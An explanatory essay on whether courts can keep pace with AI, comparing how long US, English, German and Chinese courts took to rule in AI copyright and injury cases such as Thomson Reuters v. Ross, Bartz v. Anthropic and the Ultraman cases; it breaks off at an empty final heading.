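# Speed of adjudication and whether law can keep pace with AI

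## What does it take for a court to keep pace with a technology?

Adjudication is the decision of a dispute by a court, a tribunal, an arbitrator or a government agency acting as judge. In many legal systems it also makes law, because later judges must follow, or at least consider, a judge's answer to a new question. Statutes seldom mention the latest products, so judges have to work out whether an old statute on copying, defective goods or defamation covers a machine that did not exist when the legislature passed the law. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes this harder than usual because developers replace their products within months, while a disputed legal question can take years to get through the courts.

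Legal scholars call the mismatch between the speed of technology and the speed of law the pacing problem, after the subtitle of a 2011 essay collection edited by Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. Marchant attributed the gap to rules that lawmakers write for the technology of the day and then leave unchanged, and to legislatures, agencies and courts that have grown slower. In *Social Change* (1922), the American sociologist William Ogburn had already described a "cultural lag" between new machines and the customs and laws that surround them. One of his main examples was factory accidents. Machinery spread through American industry from about 1870, but for some forty years injured workers still had to sue under rules that judges had made for small workshops. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) complicates the case for faster law. It argues that early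 in a technology's life people know too little about its harms to control it well, and that by the time they know enough, control has become expensive.

### From complaint to rule

Suppose an illustrator in San Francisco finds that an image generator produces near copies of her drawings, and she sues the company behind it for copyright infringement. Her case begins with a complaint in a federal district court, the lowest of the three levels of US federal courts. The company will probably answer with a motion to dismiss, which argues that the law gives her no claim even if every fact she alleges is true. If the judge denies the motion, the two sides enter discovery, in which they demand documents from each other and question witnesses under oath. In an AI case, the documents can include training data and source code. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, a decision without trial on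 the ground that the important facts are not in real dispute. The case goes to trial only if summary judgment does not resolve it.

The judge can decide the disputed legal question (for example, whether training on her drawings is "fair use", an American exception to copyright) at any of these stages, but the decision binds only the illustrator and the company. *Which Court Is Binding?* (Wayne, Painter and Mayer, 2025), a guide for law students, explains that a court must follow only the higher courts that cover its location, so a district court never binds any other court. The Supreme Court noted in a footnote to *Camreta v. Greene* (2011) that a district judge's decision does not bind even the same judge in a different case. Other judges may still adopt the decision's reasoning if it convinces them, so lawyers call it persuasive precedent, as opposed to binding precedent, which later judges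 must follow even if they disagree with it.

The appeal is the step that matters for everyone else. An appeal from San Francisco goes to the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, one of twelve regional appeals courts, where a panel of three judges normally hears it. A party normally has the right to appeal only once an order has resolved the entire case (Congressional Research Service, *The U.S. Court of Appeals*, 2026). If the company loses on fair use in the eighth month, it usually has to wait until the rest of the case is finished before a higher court will consider the point. However, a party can immediately appeal an order that grants or refuses an injunction, which is a command to do or stop doing something. A district judge can also certify that an order involves a controlling and debatable question of law, and the appeals court may then choose to consider the question early.

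When the panel publishes its opinion in the illustrator's case, every federal district court in the circuit's nine western states must follow it, and so must later panels of the Ninth Circuit. A later panel that thinks the opinion is wrong generally has to apply it anyway, until a larger group of the circuit's judges, the Supreme Court or Congress changes the rule. If the first AI dispute on some question has odd facts or poor lawyers, the result still binds courts across the region for a while.

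Ninth Circuit decisions do not bind a judge in New York. Appeals courts often disagree, and the Congressional Research Service counted 97 decisions from 2025 that opened or widened such a split and still stood in July 2026. The Supreme Court can settle a question for the whole country, but it takes few cases. In its 2024 term, it received 3,856 filings and decided 68 cases after argument. As Wayne and colleagues point out, federal district and appeals courts do not bind state courts, which matters for AI because most claims over personal injury or defamation arise under state law. A rule for the Ninth Circuit's nine states can therefore come years before a rule for all fifty.

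### Three clocks

Complaints that courts are too slow for AI tend to run together things that happen at different times in the illustrator's case.

*Time to relief* is the time from a harm or a filing until a judge or other decision-maker orders someone to stop or pay. *Time to first ruling* is the time from filing until a judge first decides the disputed legal question. *Time to binding rule* is the time from filing until a court issues a ruling that other courts must follow.

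A forum can be quick at one of these and very slow at another. Within a couple of months, the illustrator might win a preliminary injunction, an order a judge makes before deciding the full case. That stops the copying but leaves the fair-use question formally open, since the judge has only estimated who is likely to win. Or she might win the fair-use question at summary judgment and then wait another year for a jury to set the damages. If the company wins on appeal, she gets no relief, but the decision still sets the rule for the western states.

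Claimants can also get relief without a court ruling on the dispute. Courts in England and Wales issued 368,000 civil judgments between April and June 2026, and 94% of them were default judgments, according to Ministry of Justice statistics reported by the Law Gazette (2026). A court enters a default judgment for the claimant when the defendant fails to respond. The judgment is fast and enforceable, but nobody has argued a point of law, and it gives later judges no guidance. This speed helps a person with an unpaid invoice a great deal but does almost nothing to help the law keep pace with technology.

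The right measure of a court's speed depends on what people need from it. Someone whose face appears in a fabricated video needs relief. A start-up that wants to know whether it may train on news articles can use a first ruling, even one that is only persuasive. Investors and rival developers need a binding rule that lasts. A fast first ruling that an appeals court later overturns helps them little, so studies of fast courts often look at the reversal rate, the share of appealed decisions that a higher court overturns.

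### Why most disputes leave no rule

Most cases never get as far as the illustrator's did. In the year to September 30, 2025, US district courts closed 355,243 civil cases, according to the U.S. Courts' *Table C-5*. Of these, only 1,462 (about 0.4%) ended at trial, and 52,285 ended before the court had taken any action. Many of the early endings are settlements, in which the parties agree on terms, often in confidence. A settlement leaves the legal question open for later litigants, as happened when Anthropic settled *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit over the use of books in AI training. In arbitration, a private decision-maker hired by the parties does decide the dispute, but the decision binds only those parties and frequently stays secret.

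American appeals judges can decide a case with a reasoned opinion that sets no binding precedent, by designating it "unpublished", though the public can read many of these opinions online. Brown, Ford and colleagues (2021), in *Is Unpublished Unequal?*, found that federal judges resolved more than 87% of appeals this way over the five years to 2020. The opinions were typically short, with abbreviated accounts of the facts and the law, and some were a single sentence. Unpublished opinions still resolved 85.9% of appeals in the year to September 30, 2025, according to the U.S. Courts' *Table B-12*. The share ranged from 61.9% in the First Circuit, around Boston, to 92.2% in the Ninth, which includes the headquarters of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

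The odds for an AI case may differ widely from those percentages, because publication depends heavily on the kind of dispute and the kind of party, as Brown and colleagues found in a study of more than 400,000 appeals. Between 2008 and 2018, judges published 2.1% of decisions in appeals by people without a lawyer and 17.4% in civil appeals overall. They published more than twice that overall share in commercial matters, and 59% in environmental ones. A copyright fight between a publisher and an AI developer, with good lawyers on both sides and a new legal question, has a far better chance of a published opinion than the average appeal. A person who sues alone over what a chatbot told them does not have that advantage. If rules on AI come mainly from disputes between companies, the law will probably settle the companies' questions first.

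In China, a court's judgment does not formally bind lower courts, as Chambers' *Litigation 2026* (2025), a guide for practitioners, explains, but the Supreme People's Court selects some decisions to issue as "guiding cases", which have persuasive authority. In 2025 it issued 20 of these and 641 "typical cases", less formal models that the court's president prefers for steering lower courts, according to Zhu and Finder (2026) in *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II*.

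### How long ordinary cases take

The median length of a civil case is a poor measure of how quickly US district courts resolve contested questions of law. In the year to June 30, 2026, the median was only 6.9 months from filing to closing, according to the U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile* (2026). That figure includes every case the parties dropped or settled early, and nearly a third of the year's civil filings were petitions from prisoners. The median can also change sharply from one year to the next: it was 22.5 months a year earlier, when the courts closed an unusually large number of cases and the number of pending cases more than three years old fell by half.

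For cases that go to trial, the better guide is the median time from filing to trial, which was 33.7 months nationally. It was 38.4 months in the Southern District of New York, which covers Manhattan, and 66.4 in Washington, D.C. The national figure rose from 28.3 months in 2021 to 35.7 in 2023 and has fallen slightly each year since, which gives only weak support to Marchant's claim that courts are getting slower.

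For appeals decided in the year to September 30, 2025, the median time from filing in the lower court to the last opinion on appeal was 33.9 months, according to the U.S. Courts' *Table B-4*, which covers all types of case. The median was 32.0 months in the Ninth Circuit and 48.9 in the Second, which includes New York. This is the closest official measure of how long courts take to produce a binding rule, but it makes them look faster than they are because most of the opinions it counts were unpublished and set no binding precedent.

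The appeal itself accounted for about ten of those months. The parties took a median of six months to file their briefs, and over four more passed before the judges heard argument or took the case on the briefs alone. After an oral argument, the judges took 3.2 months to produce their opinion (1.4 in the Ninth Circuit). Most of the delay is therefore preparation and queueing rather than judges making up their minds. A court can shorten both with deadlines or more staff, as long as the lawyers still have time to prepare properly.

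England and Wales measure only the wait for trial. The Law Gazette reported that the median wait for claims other than small claims was 55.9 weeks, or about 13 months, in April to June 2026, more than six weeks shorter than a year earlier. Small claims took 41 weeks.

The European Commission's *2026 EU Justice Scoreboard* (2026) estimates the length of cases by "disposition time", the number of cases pending divided by the number resolved during the year. A court with 500 cases pending and 1,000 resolved has a disposition time of half a year. This is how long it would need to clear its pending cases at its present rate, and no actual case need have lasted that long. For contested civil and commercial cases at first instance in 2024, the disposition time was under 150 days in the Czech Republic, according to the Czech Supreme Court (2026), and about 737 days in Greece, according to The Pappas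 Post's *2026 EU Justice Scorecard Highlights Persistent Delays in Greek Justice System* (2026), although the two countries apply much of the same European law. Two further levels of court in Greece would add 666 and then 319 days, for a total of more than four and a half years.

Suppose an AI developer replaces its leading model every quarter. It would release eleven leading models in the 33.9 months that a typical American appeal takes from first filing to final opinion, but only one or two in the time a Czech court takes to reach a first-instance judgment.

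How much delay matters depends on what the court has to decide. If the complaint is that a particular model gives dangerous medical advice, a judgment three years later concerns a product the company has already withdrawn, and the company's lawyers will argue that the next model is designed differently. Other questions stay almost the same from one model to the next, such as whether a developer may copy books for training or whether a chatbot counts as a "product" under liability law. A slow answer to those questions still applies when it arrives, although the developer will have acted as it chose for three years.

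## How long have ordinary courts taken to decide AI questions?

On September 29, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit became the first American appeals court to decide whether a company may train AI on copyrighted text without permission. The suit had been filed almost six years and five months earlier. No other American case about AI training has produced a binding rule.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence

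Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database that lawyers use to search court decisions. Its editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in each decision. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine that took a legal question in plain English and returned relevant passages from decisions. To train it, Ross needed examples of questions paired with good and bad answers. Ross asked to license Westlaw's material, but Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor. Ross then bought about 25,000 memos from a company called LegalEase, whose lawyers had used Westlaw headnotes to write the questions. Each memo paired one question with four to six passages from decisions, which the lawyers labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant.

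Thomson Reuters sued in the federal district court in Delaware in May 2020. "A few years of discovery" followed, according to *Does Training an AI Model Using Copyrighted Works Infringe the Owner's Copyright* (2025), by the law firm Ropes & Gray. The first judge left for another court in 2022, and Stephanos Bibas, a Third Circuit judge, took over as a temporary trial judge. In September 2023 he left most of the dispute, including fair use, for a jury trial set for August 2024.

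That trial never took place. While preparing for it, Bibas reread the material and decided that his 2023 opinion was partly wrong, so he postponed the trial and invited both sides to argue summary judgment again. In February 2025, he ruled mostly for Thomson Reuters in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Bibas, 2025). He had compared 2,830 headnotes one by one with the memo questions and the judgments, and found that the memos copied 2,243 of them.

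He also rejected Ross's fair-use defence. American judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying (above all whether it is "transformative", meaning it does something new with the work), the nature of the original, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, Bibas counted the second factor for Ross because headnotes are not very creative, and the third because users of the search engine never saw them. He counted the first and fourth against Ross because it had built a rival to Westlaw and harmed a possible market in data for training AI, and he treated the fourth as the most important.

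Ross would normally have had to wait for a trial on the remaining headnotes before appealing. At both parties' request, however, Bibas certified two questions for an early appeal: whether the headnotes were original enough for copyright, and whether Ross's use was fair. The Third Circuit took the appeal in June 2025. Ross filed its opening brief on September 22, according to *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* on the litigation tracker ChatGPT Is Eating the World, and the judges heard argument on June 11, 2026. They decided the case 110 days later, close to the national median of 3.2 months. They filed the opinion under seal and released it the next day, according to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, a consultant's commentary (Brinsa, 2026).

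The panel upheld both of Bibas's answers. Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She wrote that the headnotes had a creative spark and that Ross had used them for a very similar purpose to compete directly with Westlaw.

The first ruling took 41 months if the 2023 opinion counts, but that opinion only sent the fair-use question to a jury. The first ruling to answer the question took 57 months, and a binding rule took 77. The time to relief is still unknown, since no court has yet ordered Ross to pay anything. Bibas left several matters for trial, including which copyrights had expired and whether Ross copied another 5,367 headnotes. Ross closed in 2021, citing the cost of the litigation.

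### Does the Ross ruling cover chatbots?

Ross's software could only return existing passages from judgments, and Montgomery-Reeves noted that it was not generative AI, the kind that creates new text or images. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that the panel "went out of its way" to make this point, and that copyright lawyers expected litigants to test the ruling's reach almost immediately.

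Commentators disagree about what will happen when they do. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), a post on the blog of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, takes the position stated in its title. One argument for that view is that Ross lost even though its users never saw the headnotes, so a chatbot that can summarise a newspaper's reporting for its readers hardly looks safer. Brinsa similarly reads the opinion as turning on the model's purpose. On that reading, the technology matters little, and any developer whose product competes with its training material should be concerned.

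But Ross trained a tool with one use, the same as Westlaw's. A large language model writes code, translates and answers questions on thousands of subjects, so it is much harder to call it a substitute for any one book in its training data. Before oral argument, Jahner (2026) predicted in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that the judges' treatment of market harm would decide how much the case meant for Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

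The hardest part of the market question is whether a developer harms a copyright owner by training on its work without paying for a licence. If lost licence fees count as harm, almost every owner can show harm once some developers pay for data, as many now do. Judge Bibas counted lost fees, but two federal judges in San Francisco who ruled on generative models in June 2025 did not. One of them, Vince Chhabria, thought the argument circular, because an owner loses a fee only if the law required the developer to pay it.

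*Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), from Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that favours wide access to authors' work, criticises both the court's fair-use ruling and its handling of merger. Under the merger rule, copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea, as there may be for a one-sentence summary of a point of law.

The ruling binds federal district courts only in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, while most of the large suits against AI developers are in California and New York. That limit may matter less than it seems, because many AI companies are incorporated in Delaware, where a copyright owner can usually sue them and a judge has to start from *Ross*. The companies would probably ask to move such a case to California, and the parties would then spend months arguing over the request.

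### New York Times v. OpenAI

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in Manhattan on December 27, 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT. The suit is probably the most closely watched AI copyright case. *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (2026), by Georgetown law professor Wilf-Townsend, cites a count of 105 such cases.

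The judge, Sidney Stein, let the main claims go ahead in April 2025, more than fifteen months after filing. That month a panel of federal judges sent him similar suits from California to handle alongside the *Times* case. The parties then fought for most of a year over evidence. The newspapers wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs, to see how often the chatbot reproduced their articles, and OpenAI objected that this would expose users' private chats. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

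Wilf-Townsend found that by May 2026 the docket, the court's numbered list of everything filed in the case, held over 1,300 entries. In the first months of that year it grew from entry 1,082, a request for logs from Microsoft's Copilot, to entry 1,266, a letter about the terms for questioning an expert witness. The count is a rough guide at best, because a one-page letter and a hundred-page motion each add one entry. But the entries do show that in early 2026 the lawyers were not yet arguing about fair use.

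In late summer, Microsoft asked the judge to rule that training on books and news is fair use (Law360, *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*). In October, the news organisations asked him not to (Law360, *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*). On October 30, OpenAI published extracts from 20 supporting briefs, including one from the US government (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief supporting neither side. It argues that training the models was probably fair use, but that ChatGPT's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in its answers probably is not.

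Those are separate questions, and the second barely existed when the *Times* sued. New issues can arise during a slow case as the product changes.

On November 2, 2026, according to Rijo, the publishers in the case were asserting rights in 10.8 million works and still waiting for a first ruling on the central question. That was 34 months after filing, by which time the median American appeal has its final opinion. If Stein ruled at the end of 2026 and allowed an immediate appeal that took as long as the one in *Ross*, a binding rule for New York would come in the spring of 2028.

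### Bartz v. Anthropic

Three authors sued Anthropic in San Francisco in August 2024 for using their books to train its language model, Claude. Judge William Alsup ruled on fair use ten months later, on June 23, 2025. He called the training "exceedingly transformative" and held that it was fair use, as was scanning print books that Anthropic had bought. But he held that fair use did not cover the more than seven million pirated books Anthropic had downloaded to build a permanent library.

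In July the judge allowed the authors to sue on behalf of everyone whose books were in the pirated collections, and he had set a trial for December. US copyright law allows damages of at least $750 per infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. With around half a million works in the class, even the minimum came to several hundred million dollars, and the maximum was far more than Anthropic could have paid. The company settled within weeks for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book.

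The case moved very fast by two of the three measures. The first ruling took ten months, and the plaintiffs had a settlement about a year after filing. But because the case settled, the Ninth Circuit never reviewed Alsup's reasoning, and his opinion on training remains persuasive rather than binding. His speed may well have contributed to the settlement, because the trial date left Anthropic only months to decide whether to risk the company on a jury trial.

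Two days later, on June 25, 2025, Chhabria, who sits in the same district but was not bound by Alsup's ruling, decided a similar suit against Meta. Meta won because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their market, but Chhabria wrote that in many circumstances training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal. He also criticised Alsup for giving too little weight to the possibility that AI-written books could flood the market. Developers then had two trial-court rulings on the same question and could not safely rely on either.

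### Thaler v. Perlmutter

One AI question got a binding answer at a more ordinary pace. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register copyright in an image, naming his AI system as its author, and the US Copyright Office refused. He sued in June 2022, lost in August 2023, and lost again in the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit in March 2025. The Supreme Court then declined to hear the case. The binding appeals ruling came 33 months after he sued, less than half as long as in *Ross*.

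There was no discovery in *Thaler*. The judges worked from the Copyright Office's file, and Thaler had said in his application that no human created the image. The courts therefore only had to decide whether the Copyright Act requires a human author, and they said it does.

### England and Germany

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued the British company Stability AI in the High Court in London in January 2023, alleging that Stability had copied millions of Getty's pictures to train an image generator, Stable Diffusion. British copyright law covers copying in the United Kingdom, so the training claim depended on where the training had taken place. In December 2023 the judge refused to throw out the claim before trial because settling that question required evidence. The trial began in June 2025, and near its end Getty dropped the claim because it could not show that the training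 had happened in the United Kingdom.

The court gave judgment on November 4, 2025, 34 months after filing. On the remaining copyright question, it held that Stability did not infringe by supplying the finished model in Britain, because the model does not store copies of the photographs. Getty won a narrow point about trade marks, because some early versions of the generator had produced images with its watermark. In December the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the copyright question. The case did not decide whether a developer may train on copyrighted pictures in Britain, which was the question most people had wanted it to answer.

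A week after the Getty judgment, a regional court in Munich reached the opposite conclusion on whether a model can contain copies. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, had sued OpenAI in November 2024 over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT reproduced almost word for word in response to simple requests. The court held that the model contained the lyrics, that this was copying, and that the European exception for text and data mining did not cover it. It also held OpenAI, rather than the user, responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. The court took a year to decide the case. It ordered OpenAI to stop and found that it owed damages, although OpenAI could appeal.

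The outcomes differed partly because nobody had to argue about whether the model could reproduce the song lyrics. The German case was also faster partly because OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained on the lyrics and German procedure has nothing like American discovery, so the judges could decide after one hearing. Their judgment does not formally bind any other German court.

### Two injury cases

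Copyright cases turn mainly on documents. When someone has died, the court also has to establish what happened and who caused it.

In April 2019 a Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver had been reaching for his phone. Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla in 2021, and in June 2025 a federal judge in Miami let a jury decide the claims that Autopilot was badly designed and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers of its limits. On August 1, 2025, the jury put a third of the blame on Tesla and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including punitive damages. In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict.

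The verdict came more than four years after the suit was filed and more than six years after the crash, by which time Tesla had replaced the software and hardware involved. It awarded the family a large sum but set no rule for other cases, because juries do not give reasons and their findings bind only the parties.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* moved much faster. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot on the Character.AI app. She sued in federal court in Orlando that October. The companies argued that the chatbot's words were constitutionally protected speech. In May 2025, seven months after filing, Judge Anne Conway declined to hold at that stage that the words were speech, and let Garcia's claims go ahead on the basis that the app is a product that can have a defective design. It was one of the first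 rulings anywhere on whether product liability law applies to a chatbot.

Conway's ruling was also the last in the case. In January 2026 Garcia and the companies, which included Google, told the court that they had agreed to settle. Other judges can follow Conway's reasoning, but she decided only whether the claims could continue and expressly left the question of speech open.

These cases attracted attention because they were unusual, so they don't give a reliable average. They show that the three timelines have little to do with one another.

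| Case | Filed | First answer to the main question | Money or order against the defendant | Binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross | May 2020 | 57 months | None by September 2026 | 77 months |
| New York Times v. OpenAI | December 2023 | None after 34 months | None | None |
| Bartz v. Anthropic | August 2024 | 10 months | Settlement after about 12 months | None |
| Thaler v. Perlmutter | June 2022 | 14 months | None, as Thaler lost | 33 months |
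| Getty v. Stability AI (London) | January 2023 | 34 months, on supplying the model only | Minor trade mark finding | Judgment binds lower courts only; permission to appeal December 2025 |
| GEMA v. OpenAI (Munich) | November 2024 | 12 months | 12 months, open to appeal | None from a regional court |
| Benavides v. Tesla | Spring 2021 | About 50 months | About 51 months, by jury verdict | None from a trial court |
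| Garcia v. Character Technologies | October 2024 | 7 months, provisional | Settlement after about 15 months | None |

### What takes the time, and what a judge could shorten

Of the 77 months in *Ross*, about 41 passed before the first summary judgment opinion, and another 17 while Bibas reconsidered it. Getting permission for the early appeal took four months, and the appeal took fifteen. Three-quarters of the time therefore passed in the trial court before anyone could ask a higher court for a rule.

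Cases can stall over which court should hear them. Getty also sued Stability in Delaware in February 2023. Stability argued that the court had no jurisdiction over it, and the parties were still disputing this in August 2025, when Getty dropped the case and refiled it in San Francisco. Thirty months had passed without a ruling on the merits. This is probably the easiest delay for judges to shorten, because the question is narrow and they can rule on it within weeks if they strictly limit the evidence. Claimants can often avoid it by suing where the defendant has its headquarters.

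Consolidating similar suits before one judge avoids a lot of duplicated work, but it also tends to slow the first case to the pace of the group as new claimants bring new works and complaints. Stein did not choose to take on the California suits, but a judge in his position can still decide fair use on one claim first and let the others wait. That ruling may not apply to the other claims, because a newspaper article that a chatbot summarises the same morning raises different market questions from a ten-year-old novel.

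**Discovery.** Courts ruled fastest when the parties agreed on the main facts or when few facts were needed. Alsup let Anthropic argue fair use before he decided whether the case could cover other authors, which postponed most of the evidence until he had answered the legal question. Stein's case was harder because the *Times* alleges that ChatGPT gives its articles to users, and only the logs can show how often. The plaintiffs in Alsup's case did not allege that Anthropic's model gave their work to users.

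*Benavides* shows the risk of cutting discovery too far. *The Washington Post* reported in August 2025 that Tesla had said it could not find key data from the crash, and that the family's lawyers then hired a hacker who recovered it from the car's computer. The data became important evidence at trial. If the judge had set a one-year limit, the family might have lost quickly.

Wilf-Townsend points out that some judges have deliberately put off the legal question until discovery establishes the facts. That is often sensible, but in the London case the success of the biggest claim depended on one fact, where the training took place, and Getty dropped the claim only at the end of the trial. English judges can order a separate early hearing on a single issue. If they had held one on the place of training in 2024, Getty would have learned at least a year earlier that it needed to bring a different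 claim or sue in a different country.

A trial judge can't control the pace of an appeal but can affect when it starts. If Bibas had not certified his two questions, Ross would have had to go through a trial on thousands of headnotes before it could appeal. An appeals court can speed up the appeal itself. In *Ross*, almost nine months passed between the opening brief and the argument, and the Third Circuit could have ordered a faster schedule.

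Wilf-Townsend argues that judges already have the tools to move faster and should put more weight on answering promptly, partly because a practice becomes harder to rule against once an industry has grown up around it. But he accepts that judges have good reasons to take their time over new and complex questions. *Ross* gives some support to both points. The 41 months before the first opinion look excessive for a dispute about 25,000 memos. The next 17 months are harder to criticise, because the judge used them to correct what he had come to see as his own mistake, and three appeals judges later agreed with the correction.

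## Have China's internet courts made rules on AI faster?

Nine days after *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in Manhattan, a company that licenses the Japanese superhero Ultraman sued the operator of an AI image generator in Guangzhou. The Guangzhou court gave judgment in February 2024, one month and three days after the filing. In November 2026 the *Times* was still waiting for a first ruling on fair use.

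China's three internet courts, in Hangzhou, Beijing and Guangzhou, hear disputes about online conduct and do nearly all of their work online. They have given some of the world's earliest rulings on AI, but a Chinese judgment does not formally bind other courts. Developers and claimants had to wait for the Supreme People's Court to set a rule that judges across the country would follow.

### How the internet courts work

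The Hangzhou court opened in August 2017 in Alibaba's home city, and the other two followed in September 2018. They belong to the lowest tier of Chinese courts, but each hears internet cases from its whole city. A 2018 rule gave them eleven types of case, including disputes over online purchases, online loans, domain names, online copyright infringement and online attacks on a person's reputation. A revised rule added disputes over data, personal information and virtual property from November 2025.

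A claimant verifies their identity on the court's website and uploads the complaint and evidence. The court notifies the defendant electronically, often tries mediation, and holds the hearing by video. Judges accept files time-stamped by a service that uses a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. This suits disputes about what an AI system produces, because the claimant can type a prompt, record the result and submit the recording.

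The losing party can appeal to an intermediate court in the same city or, in copyright cases from Beijing and Guangzhou, to a specialised intellectual property court. The appeal decision is normally final. Some of the internet courts' speed comes from Chinese procedure in general, which also sets deadlines for ordinary courts and has nothing like American discovery. The deadlines are usually six months for a first judgment, three months in simple cases and three months for an appeal, although courts can extend them.

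The best-known figures come from a Supreme People's Court white paper, summarised in China Justice Observer's *China's Supreme Court Issues a White Paper on Chinese Courts*. By October 31, 2019, the three courts had accepted 118,764 cases and closed 88,401, more than nine in ten of them entirely online. The average case took 38 days, about half as long as before, and the average hearing took 45 minutes. About 98% of parties did not appeal the first judgment. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN reports in *How China leverages technology to empower the judiciary in the digital age* that the courts handled 70,635 cases in 2023 and heard 99.71% of them remotely. It adds that higher courts reversed or sent back a smaller share of their judgments than of traditional courts' judgments, but gives no numbers.

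All these figures come from the courts, which have an interest in presenting the experiment as a success, and people may decline to appeal because the sums are small. The 38-day average is a poor guide to AI cases because it covers huge numbers of routine disputes over purchases and small loans. Most of the AI rulings with public dates took several months.

### A copyright in Beijing

On February 24, 2023, a man named Li used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a photorealistic portrait of a young woman at dusk. He chose the model, wrote prompts describing what to include and what to exclude, and adjusted the settings. Two days later, he posted it on the social network Xiaohongshu. On March 2, a blogger named Liu used it to illustrate an article, with Li's watermark cropped out. Li sued for an apology and compensation.

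The judges tested the software during the case and found that changing a few prompts or settings produced a different picture. They reasoned that Li's choices and corrections reflected his taste and judgment, so the image was an original work of art, according to the Beijing Internet Court's *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), a collection of its own AI cases. Since Chinese law allows only people and organisations to be authors, the copyright belonged to Li. In November 2023, less than nine months after Liu's post, the court ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan, about $70. Neither side appealed.

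The result conflicts less with *Thaler v. Perlmutter* than it seems to, because Li claimed to be the author himself, which Thaler never did. The American courts therefore did not have to decide how much prompting would make someone an author.

Later Chinese courts have been stricter. Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) describes a fairly liberal approach to copyright in AI output in 2023 and 2024, followed by gradual tightening. In June 2026, the law firm Merits & Tree's newsletter *人工智能月刊* (2026) reported that the Guangzhou Internet Court had refused to treat an AI illustration as a copyright work because the claimant had too little evidence of the creative process. That decision is compatible with the 2023 ruling, since Li had been able to show his prompts and settings. The 2023 ruling did not mean that every AI picture has copyright, but for more than two years there was no higher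 authority to make that clear.

### Two Ultraman cases, two grounds for liability

The defendant in Guangzhou ran a website with a chatbot and an image generator. Its image generator used another company's model through a software connection. When the claimant typed a request such as "generate an Ultraman Dyna", the site returned a picture that closely resembled the character.

On February 8, the Guangzhou Internet Court (2024) held the operator of a generative AI service directly liable for copyright infringement, possibly the first court anywhere to do so. According to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement* (2024), the judges found that the operator had infringed the rights to reproduce and adapt the Ultraman character. They ordered it to block the images, for example with keyword filters, and to pay 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) of the 300,000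 claimed. They refused to order it to remove Ultraman pictures from the training data, because it had not trained the model. The company that had trained the model was not a defendant, and the judges did not address its liability.

The operator's fault also mattered, but mainly to the damages. The court looked at the duties that China's 2023 rules on generative AI place on providers, such as running a complaints system, warning users against infringement and labelling AI images. The operator had fallen short of these duties, so it had to pay damages.

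The same licensing company brought a second case in the Hangzhou Internet Court on February 20, 2024. Users had uploaded pictures of Ultraman to a platform and used them to train models that could draw the character, and anyone on the platform could then generate new pictures with those models. The platform argued that it supplied a neutral tool, that users had chosen and uploaded the material, and that it removed infringing content after a complaint.

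The court ruled against the platform on September 25, and the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court decided the appeal on December 30, according to a case summary by the law firm CMS. The judges treated the users as the copyright infringers and held the platform liable for helping them (contributory liability) because it had not taken adequate measures to prevent infringement. The platform had to stop the infringement and pay 30,000 yuan, about $4,000.

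The difference between the two grounds affects what a company has to do. Under the Guangzhou reasoning, the operator makes the infringing copy, so a company with good filters and a prompt complaints desk could probably avoid damages but still face an order to stop. The same precautions could defeat the whole claim under the Hangzhou reasoning, because the platform is liable only if it failed to take them. The facts explain some of the difference, since it is more natural to blame users who uploaded the pictures than users who typed a character's name. But a start-up running an ordinary image generator in a third city could not tell in early 2025 which approach its local court would take.

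The Hangzhou appeal is probably the more impressive example of speed. The first ruling took seven months, the same as in *Garcia* and three months less than in *Bartz*. The appeal then took two months, so the claimant had a final decision from a higher court just over ten months after filing. In *Ross*, the appeal alone took fifteen months.

However, neither Chinese court had to decide whether a developer may train a model on copyrighted work without permission, which was the main question in *Ross* and *Bartz*. The Hangzhou judges did discuss it, and favoured a lenient approach to the data that goes into a model and a stricter one to its output. CMS calls this China's first judgment that training is fair use. That seems too strong, because the dispute concerned a platform's responsibility for its users, and the platform lost.

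### A cloned voice and a chatbot's promise

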